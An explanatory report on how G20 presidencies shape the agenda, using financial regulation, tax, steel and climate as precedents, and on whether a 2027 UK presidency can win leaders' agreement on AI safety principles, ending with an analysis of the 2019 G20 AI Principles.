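# AI safety on the G20 agenda: what presidencies have achieved and whether leaders can agree principles

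## How the G20 works and what its presidency controls

The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal forum in which 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union discuss economic policy. Its chair changes every year. In September 2026, with the United States as chair, G20 ministers agreed to the Carolina Principles, which take a light-touch approach to emerging technologies. The United Kingdom, which chairs in 2027, wants leaders to agree on AI safety principles called the Manchester Compact. Whether it succeeds depends partly on what a G20 chair controls.

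AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse (such as planning a cyberattack), accidents or a loss of human control. Much of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. G20 texts tend to use a broader term, "responsible AI", which also covers fairness, privacy, transparency and access for poorer countries. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, a commentary from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), credits the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 for "responsible AI governance" alongside climate, debt and food security. Leaders could agree on responsible AI measures, such as opposing hiring tools that turn away qualified women and funding digital skills, without addressing whether anyone should test frontier models before release.

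### Members, chairs and tracks

Finance ministers and central bank governors first met as the G20 in 1999. Heads of state and government began meeting in 2008 in response to the global financial crisis. The members account for about 80% of world GDP and 60% of the world's population, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025). The African Union joined in 2023, the only enlargement so far. The group has no charter, founding treaty or permanent secretariat. It decides by consensus, and its commitments have no legal force.

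At Cannes in 2011, leaders agreed to rotate the presidency among five regional groups of countries. When a group's turn comes, each country in it has an equal claim to the presidency, according to the G20's website. The arrangement took effect with China's presidency in 2016. South Africa completed the first cycle in 2025, and the United States began the second.

The previous, current and next presidencies form a troika, which is supposed to carry work across the handovers. Fewer than half of the members told the South African G20 Presidency that the troika had been effective in following up past commitments. South Africa's experience gives some support to those doubts. As the outgoing chair, it had a place in the 2026 troika under the Cannes arrangement. But the United States, which drew up the list of participants, did not invite it to the finance ministers' meeting of September 2026, the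 Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*.

The G20's work each year is divided into two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks lead the Finance Track. In the Sherpa Track, the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, negotiate the summit text and oversee work on subjects such as health, energy and digital policy. Both tracks have working groups of officials. There were 21 of these groups in November 2025, 15 of them in the Sherpa Track, before the United States cut the number for 2026. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, the host country often coordinates more than 60 ministerial and working-group meetings a year. The Digital Economy Working Group has handled most of the work on AI. Presidencies can also set up temporary task forces, as South Africa did for AI in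 2025, though only 30% of members consider such bodies effective.

Guest countries, international organisations and outside interests can contribute to G20 discussions but cannot block an agreement. The presidency invites the guest countries. Members agreed in 2010 to a limit of five, but later presidencies have not always kept to that limit. International organisations such as the OECD, a policy body of mostly rich countries, supply papers, monitor whether members keep their promises and hold much of the institutional memory that would otherwise sit with a secretariat. Outside interests take part through 13 engagement groups, including the B20 for business, the T20 for think tanks and the C20 for civil society. These groups submit recommendations but do not negotiate. When members were asked whose contributions they valued most, 95% named the B20 and 45% named the C20, which suggests that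 an AI company has an easier route to the negotiators than a campaign group does.

### From a priorities note to a line in the declaration

Suppose a presidency wants leaders to declare that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. It begins by announcing its priorities for the year. On 1 December 2025, the US State Department promised to return the G20 to its "core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity" (text reproduced in the Global Summitry Project's *Something of a Contradiction*). Its three themes were fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies, according to NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026*. AI fit easily under the technology theme, but model testing would have been harder to include because a testing requirement is a regulatory burden.

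Sherpas and finance deputies, the senior officials who prepare the ministers' meetings, then hear the presidency's plans in December. Members could challenge the priorities at this point but seem to do so rarely. In a parallel review of the Finance Track, which the South African G20 Presidency annexed to its own review, some finance officials said the opening meeting is meant to reach agreement on the year's priorities but produces little meaningful engagement with them.

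The subject next goes to a working group. The presidency circulates a note, an international organisation may present evidence, and officials from the member governments work through a draft. In the hypothetical case, officials would start adding qualifiers to the sentence on testing at this stage. A government without a testing body might ask for "where appropriate", and one whose companies build frontier models might ask for "voluntary". If the officials agree on a text, the ministers responsible for the subject can adopt it as a ministerial statement.

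A ministerial statement may go no further, because endorsement by leaders is a separate decision. The Carolina Principles reached ministerial level in September 2026. Leaders had not met by 4 December 2026; their summit in Miami was due on 14–15 December.

The presidency must also get a subject through the sherpas' negotiation before it can appear in the leaders' declaration. The presidency writes a first draft, other members comment and propose changes, and negotiators go through the disputed passages in drafting sessions. Drafts usually get longer in the process. In the Finance Track, where ministers' communiqués are negotiated in a similar way, most members were content to let the presidency alone decide how the drafting should run. That discretion is valuable because whoever writes the draft chooses the wording that other members must argue against.

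Months of work may produce only one sentence in the leaders' declaration, and the strength of the support it expresses depends largely on its verb. Leaders "endorsed" principles for protecting children online in 2021, "welcomed" the G20 AI Principles in 2019 and "took note of" a paper on digital business models in 2020. In diplomatic usage, endorsing a text means standing behind it, welcoming it means approving of it more loosely, and taking note of it may mean only acknowledging that it exists. A presidency that sought a commitment to test frontier models could end the year with leaders taking note of a ministerial statement about risk.

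| Text | Who must agree | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration | The leaders, by consensus | Political commitment at the highest level, without legal force |
| Ministerial statement | The ministers for the subject, by consensus | Political commitment by ministers, which leaders may later endorse |
| Chair's statement | The presidency alone | The chair's own account, which commits no other member |

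### When one member objects

A single government can hold up a passage in the working group, at the ministers' meeting, during the sherpas' drafting or at the summit. Objecting in the working group carries the least political risk, because few people outside the room learn of it.

When a government objects to a sentence, the chair usually softens the wording. For example, "Developers should test" becomes "we encourage approaches to testing", and negotiators keep revising until the objecting government can accept the sentence. This preserves unanimity but weakens the content somewhat. Several members think agreement justifies that loss. They told the South African presidency that the G20 has been able to deliver consensus precisely because its commitments are not binding, and they cautioned against closer monitoring for the same reason.

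If the objector will not move, the chair can keep the wording and record the dissent in a footnote or in the body of the text. The United States did something close to this at the finance ministers' meeting of September 2026, when it issued a presidency statement on trade imbalances that every member at the meeting except China supported. China had reservations about some paragraphs, iDNES.cz reported, citing the Associated Press. The statement called on countries with excessive trade surpluses to remove policies that make their growth too dependent on exports. China's dissent did the host little harm, since a country with a large surplus was unlikely to welcome such a passage, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the agreement of the others "incredible". Recording dissent would work less well for AI safety, because the United States and China are home to most developers of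 frontier models, and a testing commitment that either country opted out of would miss much of what it was meant to cover.

When members cannot agree on a joint text, the presidency can publish a "chair's statement" or "chair's summary". Members have never defined a difference between the two terms. G20 foreign ministers ended their meeting in Atlanta on 31 October 2026 without a joint text, and the United States issued its own statement, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article from the outlet's automated newsroom system. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, explained the lack of a joint text by saying that countries at war were sitting around the table. The US statement kept to subjects such as supply chains and energy security.

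Finance officials disagree about the value of such a document. Some told the Finance Track review that it can show what the great majority of members intend when a few hold out. Others warned that using it routinely would erode the G20's credibility as a forum for consensus. Another suggestion was to pair a short agreed communiqué with a chair's summary of the sensitive points that explains who disagreed and why. That combination has some appeal for a subject like AI safety, because members could agree on a narrow text and still keep a record of the wider discussion.

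A member that stays away also gives up some of its power to block. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit of November 2025. Envoys of the other members drafted the declaration without it, and leaders adopted the text the next day over US objections, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. A spokesperson for the South African president said that the text "can't be renegotiated". Argentina did not join the consensus either, but it did not object to the others going ahead, according to Dawn's *South Africa terms G20 summit ‘win for multilateralism’* (2025). However, *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, judged that the US absence had left the declaration with minimal effect.

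G20 members were still negotiating the 2026 declaration ten days before the Miami summit. A Russian ambassador, Berdyev, said they disagreed over some sections of the draft, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026).

### Adding, weighting and excluding topics

The most useful account of a rotating chair's influence comes from research on the European Union. The presidency of the EU Council passes between member states every six months, and its holder chairs most of the meetings in which national ministers and officials negotiate EU law. In *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, Tallberg (2003) argued that the many scholars who had seen the post as responsibility without power had defined influence too narrowly. He described three ways a presidency can shape the agenda. It can introduce a new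 topic (agenda-setting), give more or less weight to topics already there (agenda-structuring), or keep a topic off the agenda (agenda exclusion). He drew his examples mainly from six consecutive presidencies between 1999 and 2001.

A G20 presidency can add a topic to the agenda, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020 when it set up a working group on tourism. The group continued after the Saudi presidency but had little effect. The leaders' declarations of 2022 and 2024 contained no tourism deliverables, and about 40% of members rate the G20's work on tourism and culture as ineffective.

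Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa chaired the G20 in turn from 2022 to 2025. According to SAIIA, they moved development questions from the edge of the agenda to its centre. Carnegie Endowment's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) also treats those four years as a departure from what came before.

In 2026 the United States has used its presidency to keep topics off the G20 agenda. The administration took the G20's purpose to be narrowly economic and "stripped away the wider agenda", in the words of the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. Excluding a topic leaves few traces, because no one drafts text on it that would need to be vetoed.

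Some statistical evidence suggests that chairs shift attention in this way, though again only for the EU. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, collected the dates and lengths of Council working-party meetings from 1995 to 2014 and calculated each policy area's monthly share of meeting time. He then tested whether those shares changed when the presidency did. In almost all areas, a considerable part of the variation over time coincided with the change of chair. Häge had no direct measure of what each presidency wanted, so he could not show that the extra time went to its priorities. He described the exercise as a hoop test, meaning that a failure would have refuted the idea that chairs steer attention but a pass gives it only moderate support.

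He also cites contrary evidence from Alexandrova and Timmermans, who found in 2013 that holding the presidency made no overall difference to the agenda of the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Their finding is a reason for caution about any plan that depends on a leaders' text, although Häge notes that agenda space is tighter in the European Council than in the Council of the EU.

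Tallberg thought his argument applied beyond the EU. His later book, *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, set out a general theory of negotiation chairs and compared the EU with talks on security, trade and the environment. But the G20's rules differ from the EU's, and some of the differences favour the G20 chair while others favour the EU chair.

A G20 presidency has more control over the agenda than an EU Council presidency. The EU presidency depends on the European Commission to initiate legislation, and the Commission or any member state can demand that an item go on the Council's agenda. The G20 has no Commission and no rules of procedure, so a government can only try to persuade the chair to add an item. By custom, the EU chair is also expected to be neutral in negotiations, while G20 members do not expect such strict neutrality. The South African G20 Presidency describes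 the freedom to tailor the agenda to domestic priorities as part of the forum's flexibility, but also blames that freedom for an accumulation of initiatives.

A G20 presidency has less influence over the outcome than an EU Council presidency. Where the Council decides by qualified majority, its chair can write a compromise that wins enough votes even if a few governments remain opposed. Häge considers this one of the main sources of the chair's influence on content, though most of the studies he reviews find that influence modest. A G20 chair has to satisfy every member or fall back on recording dissent and issuing its own statements. Unlike the G20, the Council can also pass binding law and has a permanent General Secretariat to support its work. The United Kingdom can therefore bring AI safety before the G20 in 2027 with little risk of being blocked, but the powers Tallberg describes will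 not help it much if a government refuses the text.

### One year, and an inherited agenda

A G20 presidency lasts a year, twice as long as an EU presidency, but that is still a short time to introduce a new subject. The British summit is due on 27–28 November 2027, and officials and ministers would have to consider the subject early enough for the sherpas to negotiate before then. The groundwork therefore has to start before the presidency does.

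The incoming chair also takes over existing groups, unfinished reports and texts that members have already accepted. Snower, the founding president of the Global Solutions Initiative, discusses the British presidency in the essay *Preparing for a new G20 alignment*. Snower expects the United Kingdom to inherit a forum that four developing-country presidencies steered towards development and climate finance, and that the United States then steered towards strategy and technology. The newest AI text it inherits will be the Carolina Principles. The United States, which obtained them, will be in the troika with the United Kingdom as the previous chair.

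The G20 has no staff of its own, so nothing guarantees that a subject will stay on the agenda when the presidency changes. The officials who ran the negotiations remain in their national ministries, and the next presidency decides whether a working group meets again. Around 70% of members complain that there is no consolidated archive of past G20 documents, and many rely on a database at the University of Toronto. Three-quarters say that the G20 has become less effective over time, and a majority mention weak continuity from year to year among the causes. The Global Solutions Initiative warns that the G20 will become an annual exercise in signalling if every presidency resets the agenda.

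Some members would like the troika to set joint objectives spanning several years. Many others resist because this would limit each presidency's right to choose its own agenda. As long as presidencies keep that right, the United Kingdom can raise AI safety in 2027 and its successor can drop the subject in 2028.

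## 2008 to 2017: how earlier presidencies turned a new subject into lasting work

Some subjects have stayed on the G20's agenda long after the presidency that introduced them. The best known is financial regulation. Between November 2008 and April 2009, G20 leaders turned a forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which still coordinates financial rules among the major economies. The British government now cites the FSB's creation as a model for AI safety. Later summits took up fossil fuel subsidies, corporate tax avoidance, steel and climate change, with less consistent results.

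### From Washington to London

G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington on 15 November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) blamed the crisis on investors who had bought risks they did not understand and on regulators in some advanced countries who had not kept pace with financial innovation. The leaders agreed on five broad principles for reform and attached an action plan.

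The leaders called regulation "first and foremost the responsibility of national regulators" and presented international standards as a supplement, needed because markets crossed borders. They did not propose a global regulator, and they warned against over-regulation. Keeping regulation national probably made the text easier to sign, since no government had to give up any authority.

The action plan specified who had to do what. Supervisors were to set up a "college" for each major cross-border bank, where authorities from different countries would discuss its risks. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking regulation, was to study new stress-testing models. Leaders wanted the most urgent tasks done by 31 March 2009 and agreed to meet again by the end of April. Guebert, in *The G20 Washington Summit Commitments*, counted 95 commitments, 56 of them in the action plan.

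After the summit the G20 set up four working groups. According to the G20 Research Group's *Plans for the London G20 Summit 2009* (2009), India and Canada led the group on regulation and transparency, Mexico and Germany the one on international cooperation and market integrity, South Africa and Australia the one on reform of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Indonesia and France the one on the World Bank and other development banks. Pairing an advanced economy with an emerging one was general G20 practice, according to the Government of Canada (2013). This gave countries that had little say in existing financial bodies a share in the drafting.

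One of the regulation group's 25 recommendations was that governments should oversee "all systemically important institutions, markets and instruments", including hedge funds, which had largely escaped supervision. Leaders adopted nearly the same words in London a few days after the group's final report became public.

The working groups could build on an existing institution, the Financial Stability Forum (FSF), which the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors had created in 1999. It brought together national authorities, international financial institutions and the committees that write financial standards. The FSF had compiled the existing standards and picked 12 to promote worldwide. Helleiner (2010) traces some of the committees' standard-setting to the negotiation of the 1988 Basel Accord on how much capital banks should hold.

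But the FSF had a weakness that the G20 was well placed to fix. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) describes a basic legitimacy problem: the countries whose practices the standards were meant to improve were not members, which made them less committed to the standards. In Washington the leaders had said the FSF "must expand urgently" to include more emerging economies. In March 2009, before the leaders met again, the FSF decided to admit all the G20 countries, Spain and the European Commission.

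Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, chaired the London summit on 2 April 2009. In the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), leaders re-established the Financial Stability Forum as the Financial Stability Board, with a broader mandate and greater capacity. They also published a progress report on each of the 47 actions they counted in the Washington plan. The whole process took less than five months. Much of that speed came from the emergency, but the forum already had a secretariat and standards, and had already decided to expand, before the leaders arrived.

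Later summits strengthened the FSB. Leaders endorsed its charter at Pittsburgh in September 2009, called for a more permanent organisation at Cannes in 2011 and endorsed a revised charter at Los Cabos in 2012. Three countries hosted those summits, so the FSB did not depend on continued British sponsorship.

### What the FSB can and cannot do

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a secretariat in Basel and brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the IMF. Senior officials from these institutions make decisions by consensus in its plenary. Under its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012), its main tasks are to look for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate the bodies that write standards, and check whether members follow those standards. It can also write standards where no other body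 covers the subject. The charter creates no legal rights or obligations.

The rules on bankers' pay show how the system works. Before the London summit, the FSF wrote principles to stop financial firms from rewarding excessive risk-taking. Leaders endorsed them on the day the FSF published them and asked the Basel Committee to build them into its guidance by the autumn. National supervisors then had to assess the pay policies of the firms they oversaw. Any penalty had to come from a national authority using its own powers. For example, a supervisor could require a bank to hold more capital if its pay policy encouraged reckless lending.

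In return for a seat, members commit to implementing international financial standards, including the 12 the FSF had selected, and to undergoing periodic peer reviews, according to the FSB's founding announcement (Financial Stability Board, 2009). Officials from other members review what a country has done, and the FSB publishes the findings. A government that falls behind can expect criticism and recommendations, but the FSB cannot fine it, change its laws or overrule its regulators.

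A recent review shows how much this leaves to governments. Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding* reported in October 2026 that the FSB had examined whether countries could quickly supply cash to a failing bank, and found that fewer than half of the jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use. The FSB began this work after the banking turmoil of 2023, when Credit Suisse collapsed. It recommended that authorities identify their funding sources in advance, but they can decide whether to do so.

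The FSB's record is mixed. In 2025, a group led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, assessed 15 years of reforms at the request of the South African presidency. Its interim report, the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), found that the reforms to derivatives markets were largely complete and that banks had gone further than insurers and asset managers in following the pay principles. But Quarles described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" in recent years.

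The slowest major reform has been Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital and cash banks must keep as protection against losses. Supervisors agreed its final standards in December 2017 and planned to apply them from January 2022. By March 2026, about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented them or were about to, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first two G20 summits, were among those that had not implemented the standards by February 2026. The United Kingdom had moved its start date to January 2027.

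The Quarles group's final report, published in October 2026, attributed the gaps mainly to national differences in legal frameworks, market structures and political capacity, according to *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio that credited Reuters. The group also found that the FSB had sometimes given those differences too little weight in its recommendations. For emerging risks, it advised the FSB to start with high-level principles and add detailed requirements as understanding of the risk improves. The FSB is drafting non-binding guidance on AI in finance. Under the draft, firms would set risk thresholds above which an AI agent must ask a person for approval.

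Helleiner had warned in 2010 that the FSB would struggle to monitor members and encourage compliance, and suggested that a less ambitious role might serve financial stability almost as well. The London summit created a body that could keep working on the subject and show who had fallen behind, a considerable achievement for the G20, which has no staff. But the summit could not ensure that governments would keep adopting the standards once the crisis had passed.

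### Fossil fuel subsidies and corporate tax

Leaders met again in September 2009 in Pittsburgh. The United States hosted the summit, although the United Kingdom held the G20 chair that year. The G20 declared itself the premier forum for international economic cooperation. At the urging of the United States, leaders also promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term.

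The leaders did not define "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies or set a deadline for phasing them out. They asked four organisations, including the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the OECD, for analysis, but put none of them in charge. Each government decided which of its own subsidies counted, and several, including the British government, reported that they had none. Peer reviews came later and were voluntary. China and the United States reviewed each other's subsidies in 2016, and Germany and Mexico did the same in 2017.

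The G20 has not phased out fossil fuel subsidies. The IEA estimated that governments worldwide spent about $312 billion in 2009 on holding down the price of fossil fuels for consumers, and more than $1 trillion in 2022. That comparison makes the trend look worse than it was, because the IEA measures the gap between what consumers pay and the world market price. When oil and gas prices jump, as they did in 2022, the estimate rises even if no government changes its policy. Some members did cut subsidies. India stopped controlling diesel prices in 2014, and Indonesia ended most petrol subsidies at the start of 2015. Both acted while oil prices were falling, which made the change easier on consumers, so it is hard to say how much the G20 promise contributed.

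The work on corporate tax avoidance was better organised, partly because the G20 and the OECD had already worked together on tax. According to the OECD's *Washington DC, United States 2008*, leaders encouraged tax authorities in 2008 to draw on OECD work on sharing information. On the day of the London summit the OECD published a list of countries assessed against the standard for exchanging tax information, and leaders threatened countermeasures against those that fell short. Finance ministers reported in the G20's *Declaration on Further Steps to Strengthen the Financial System* (2009) that by September of that year the international forum monitoring the standard had a wider mandate and more members.

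That earlier work was mainly about secrecy, while the later project dealt with multinational companies that legally move profits to places with low taxes. For example, a company might register its brand in a low-tax country and charge its other subsidiaries large fees for using it. The profits then appear where the brand is registered, even if the customers and staff are elsewhere. Tax officials call this base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS. The OECD estimated that it cost governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year.

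The G20 adopted the OECD's 15-point action plan at St Petersburg in 2013, under the Russian presidency. The OECD delivered the full package in 2015, and leaders endorsed it at Antalya under the Turkish presidency. In 2016, under the Chinese presidency, the OECD opened the work to other countries through the Inclusive Framework, which now has more than 140 members. Every member must meet four minimum standards and accept peer review of its compliance. One standard requires the largest multinationals to tell tax authorities how much profit they make and how much tax they pay in each country.

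The BEPS project changed tax rules in many countries and lasted through several changes of presidency because the OECD's staff did the drafting throughout. The evidence that it reduced tax avoidance is weaker. The economists Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals still shifted 37% of the profits they made abroad to tax havens in 2019. In 2021 more than 130 members of the framework agreed on a global minimum tax of 15% for large companies, but the US administration declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States. Like the FSB, the OECD kept the work going but could not hold a major member to it.

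### Steel and climate

By 2016 the world's steelmakers could produce far more than they could sell. Prices had fallen, plants in Europe and the United States were closing, and their owners blamed subsidised Chinese mills. China made about half of the world's steel and held the G20 presidency that year. At the Hangzhou summit in September, leaders called for a Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, supported by the OECD.

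The forum began work in December 2016 with 33 member economies, which agreed to exchange data on their steel capacity and the subsidies that sustained it. In 2017 their ministers adopted recommendations, including removing subsidies that distort the market. China closed about 150 million tonnes of capacity between 2016 and 2018. Much of that reduction would probably have happened without the forum, because China had announced a target of 100 to 150 million tonnes in February 2016, months before the leaders called for it to be set up.

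The forum's initial three-year mandate was due to expire in 2019. China, the largest producer, refused to extend it, arguing that the forum had done its job. Most other members have continued without China, and the forum still collects data and issues recommendations. The OECD put excess capacity at about 600 million tonnes in 2024 and expected it to grow.

In June 2017, five weeks before Germany was due to host the G20 summit in Hamburg, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own targets for limiting emissions. The negotiators wrote the disagreement over climate into the leaders' declaration, although Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, could have softened the climate passage until the United States accepted it or dropped the subject.

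In the declaration, leaders took note of the American decision to withdraw from the Paris Agreement. The United States set out its own position, including an offer to help other countries use fossil fuels more cleanly. The leaders of the other members called the agreement "irreversible" and agreed to a climate and energy action plan that did not bind the United States. Every leader could accept the declaration because it made clear whose view each part expressed.

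Negotiators used a similar arrangement at the 2018 and 2019 summits. No other G20 member followed the United States out of the agreement during those years, and Russia formally joined in 2019. Hamburg is hard to credit for that, since the other members had their own reasons to stay. The text did keep a common position on record when the alternative was a vague paragraph or none. But it did not change American policy, and the practical work on emissions remained with the United Nations.

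### What the lasting cases had in common

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that might explain why some lasted. Its entries are simplified, and a few could reasonably be judged differently. "Agreement" means only that both the United States and China accepted the G20 text at the time.

| Subject | Crisis? | Technical body ready? | US–China agreement? | Follow-up mechanism? | Result |
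|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulation, 2009 | Yes | Yes, the FSF | Yes | Monitoring and peer review for all members | FSB still at work; some reforms incomplete |
| Fossil fuel subsidies, 2009 | No crisis specific to subsidies | Partly; several bodies could measure them but none was in charge | Yes | Voluntary peer review | No phase-out |
| Corporate tax avoidance, 2013 | Partly; strained budgets and public anger | Yes, the OECD | Yes | Peer review of four minimum standards | Rules widely adopted; profit shifting continues |
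| Steel overcapacity, 2016 | Yes, within the industry | Yes, the OECD | Yes, until 2019 | Data sharing and regular meetings | Forum continues without China; overcapacity persists |
| Climate at Hamburg, 2017 | No sudden crisis | Yes, the UN climate bodies | No | Left to the Paris Agreement | Dissent on record; other members reaffirmed the agreement |

The G20's most durable work was on financial regulation and corporate tax. In both, an existing organisation could turn a broad aim into defined standards, and members accepted regular reviews of their compliance. The United States and China both supported the subsidies pledge, but it had neither a common definition nor compulsory review, so their agreement was not enough by itself. The steel forum suggests that losing that agreement later does serious damage, at least when one of the two countries causes much of the problem.

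A crisis seems to have mattered mostly for speed. The FSB took less than five months to create, while the tax project took more than two years to get from an action plan to a finished package, and both lasted. A crisis also did not guarantee success. In Washington, leaders told their trade ministers to seek a breakthrough by the end of 2008 in the Doha round of talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Brown hoped that the London summit could help conclude the round. The same leaders were dealing with the same emergency, and the WTO had been running the talks for years, but members never reached an overall deal. India and the United States, among others, disagreed about how far to protect their own producers.

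Doha also shows how little the five cases can prove. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample of what the G20 has tried, and adding one more case makes having a technical body ready seem less important. With four conditions and only five cases, several other explanations fit equally well. For instance, financial regulators already knew each other and shared a professional language, while a government that cuts fuel subsidies faces opposition from drivers.

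A strong follow-up mechanism may partly result from existing agreement, because governments are more willing to accept peer review on subjects where they already intend to act. If so, a presidency that copied the FSB's structure for a subject members disagreed on would get the meetings and reports without the changes in national policy.

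## 2016 to 2019: from the digital economy to the G20 AI Principles

AI came to the G20 as part of the digital economy, a subject that China put on the leaders' agenda in 2016. In 2019, under Japan's presidency, every member accepted the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding text that includes a principle on safety. Japan could move quickly because the OECD had just finished a text that most G20 countries had approved.

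### From Hangzhou to Buenos Aires

At Antalya in 2015, G20 leaders observed that the internet economy brought both opportunities and challenges, and China built a programme on that remark. At the Hangzhou summit in September 2016, leaders endorsed the G20's *Blueprint on Innovative Growth* (2016) and adopted an initiative on the digital economy. The initiative was the first digital policy document that G20 leaders had endorsed, according to *G20 Digital Economy Development and Cooperation Initiative delivered at 2016 Hangzhou Summit* (2016), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Its aims mostly concerned access and commerce, such as bringing another 1.5 billion people online by 2020 and helping small firms use digital technology.

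The Blueprint appears to be the first text approved by leaders that mentions AI. It lists AI between cloud computing and robotics, among technologies that were changing manufacturing. An annexed plan, the G20's *New Industrial Revolution Action Plan* (2016), repeats the list and encourages members to consider how emerging technologies might affect ethics and social norms, and to cooperate more on assessing risks. The plan was about industry and jobs, though, and this advice applied to nanotechnology as much as to AI.

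In the G20's Hangzhou communiqué (2016), leaders set up a task force to continue the digital work with OECD support. They made it "subject to the priorities of the respective future G20 presidencies", so any later presidency could have dropped the subject, but the next three kept it.

Germany held the first meeting of G20 digital economy ministers, in Düsseldorf in April 2017, and produced a roadmap for later work. At the Hamburg summit that July, leaders said they would try to connect all their citizens to the internet by 2025. In 2018, Argentina concentrated on digital government, infrastructure, statistics and the gap between men's and women's use of technology. It also created an online repository where members could share their digital policies.

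The G20 leaders' declaration at Buenos Aires in December 2018, *Building Consensus for Fair and Sustainable Development*, seems to have been the first main summit text to name AI. In it, leaders promised to "continue our work on artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and new business platforms". They did not describe that work, and little had been done. But Japan took over a task force, an annual ministers' meeting and a sentence from the leaders that it could treat as a mandate.

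### The OECD finishes first

Japan had been asking for international AI principles since 2016, when it chaired the G7 and proposed guidelines for AI research to the group's technology ministers. The OECD began its own policy work on AI the same year. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to convene an expert group to work out what such principles should cover.

The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, campaign groups, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee wrote a draft from the group's results and approved it in March, and the OECD's governing council adopted it on 22 May. According to the OECD, its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments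 that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The council also told the committee to report on implementation after five years.

The OECD's 36 members and six other countries had adopted the principles before G20 ministers met (The Japan Times, 2019). Eleven of the 19 countries in the G20 belonged to the OECD, and Argentina and Brazil were among the six others. Thirteen G20 countries, including the United States, had therefore accepted the whole text before Japan presented it to them. Japan mainly had to persuade China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

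### The annex from Tsukuba

G20 trade and digital economy ministers held their first joint meeting on 8 and 9 June 2019 in Tsukuba, Japan. Their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) committed them to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles in an annex. The annex reproduces almost word for word the text that the OECD had adopted less than three weeks earlier.

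Five principles in the G20 AI Principles (2019) apply mainly to "AI actors", which the OECD defines as people and organisations with an active role in a system's life, including those that deploy or operate it:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- Human-centered values and fairness: respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and leave room for people to make decisions.
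- Transparency and explainability: tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the result.
- Robustness, security and safety: keep systems working properly and manage their risks.
- Accountability: answer for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles.

Five recommendations address governments:

- Invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment.
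- Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, meaning infrastructure, technologies and ways to share data and knowledge.
- Create a policy environment that helps AI systems move from research into use.
- Give people the skills to work with AI, and support workers who lose their jobs.
- Cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and on ways to measure AI development.

Ministers "supported" the principles but only "took note of" the recommendations, which told governments what to do. A year later, digital ministers supported both lists, but "in accordance with national priorities", in the text reposted as Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. The annex also lacks the OECD's definitions and its duty to report on progress, so the G20 took the standard's content without its follow-up arrangements.

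### What the safety principle covers

Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lifecycle and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". This applies in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. AI actors should keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later analyse why it produced a given result. They should also manage risks at every stage, including bias and risks to privacy, digital security and safety.

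The principle includes foreseeable misuse. If a company can foresee that some customers will use its chatbot to plan cyberattacks, it should manage that risk both while building the model and after release, and cannot simply blame the customers.

But the company decides what counts as "unreasonable". The principle sets no threshold and names no dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. It does not call for tests before release, outside checks on a developer's results, or reports to a government after an accident. The same sentence covers a system that treats loan applicants unfairly and one that could help disable a power grid.

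The annex mentions testing as a way to promote AI rather than to restrain it. Under the annex, governments should consider "a controlled environment in which AI systems can be tested, and scaled-up", which describes regulatory sandboxes where firms try out new products under supervision. The 2019 text also has no clause on stopping a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The closest provision, a reference to "capacity for human determination" under human-centered values, is mainly about leaving people a say in decisions.

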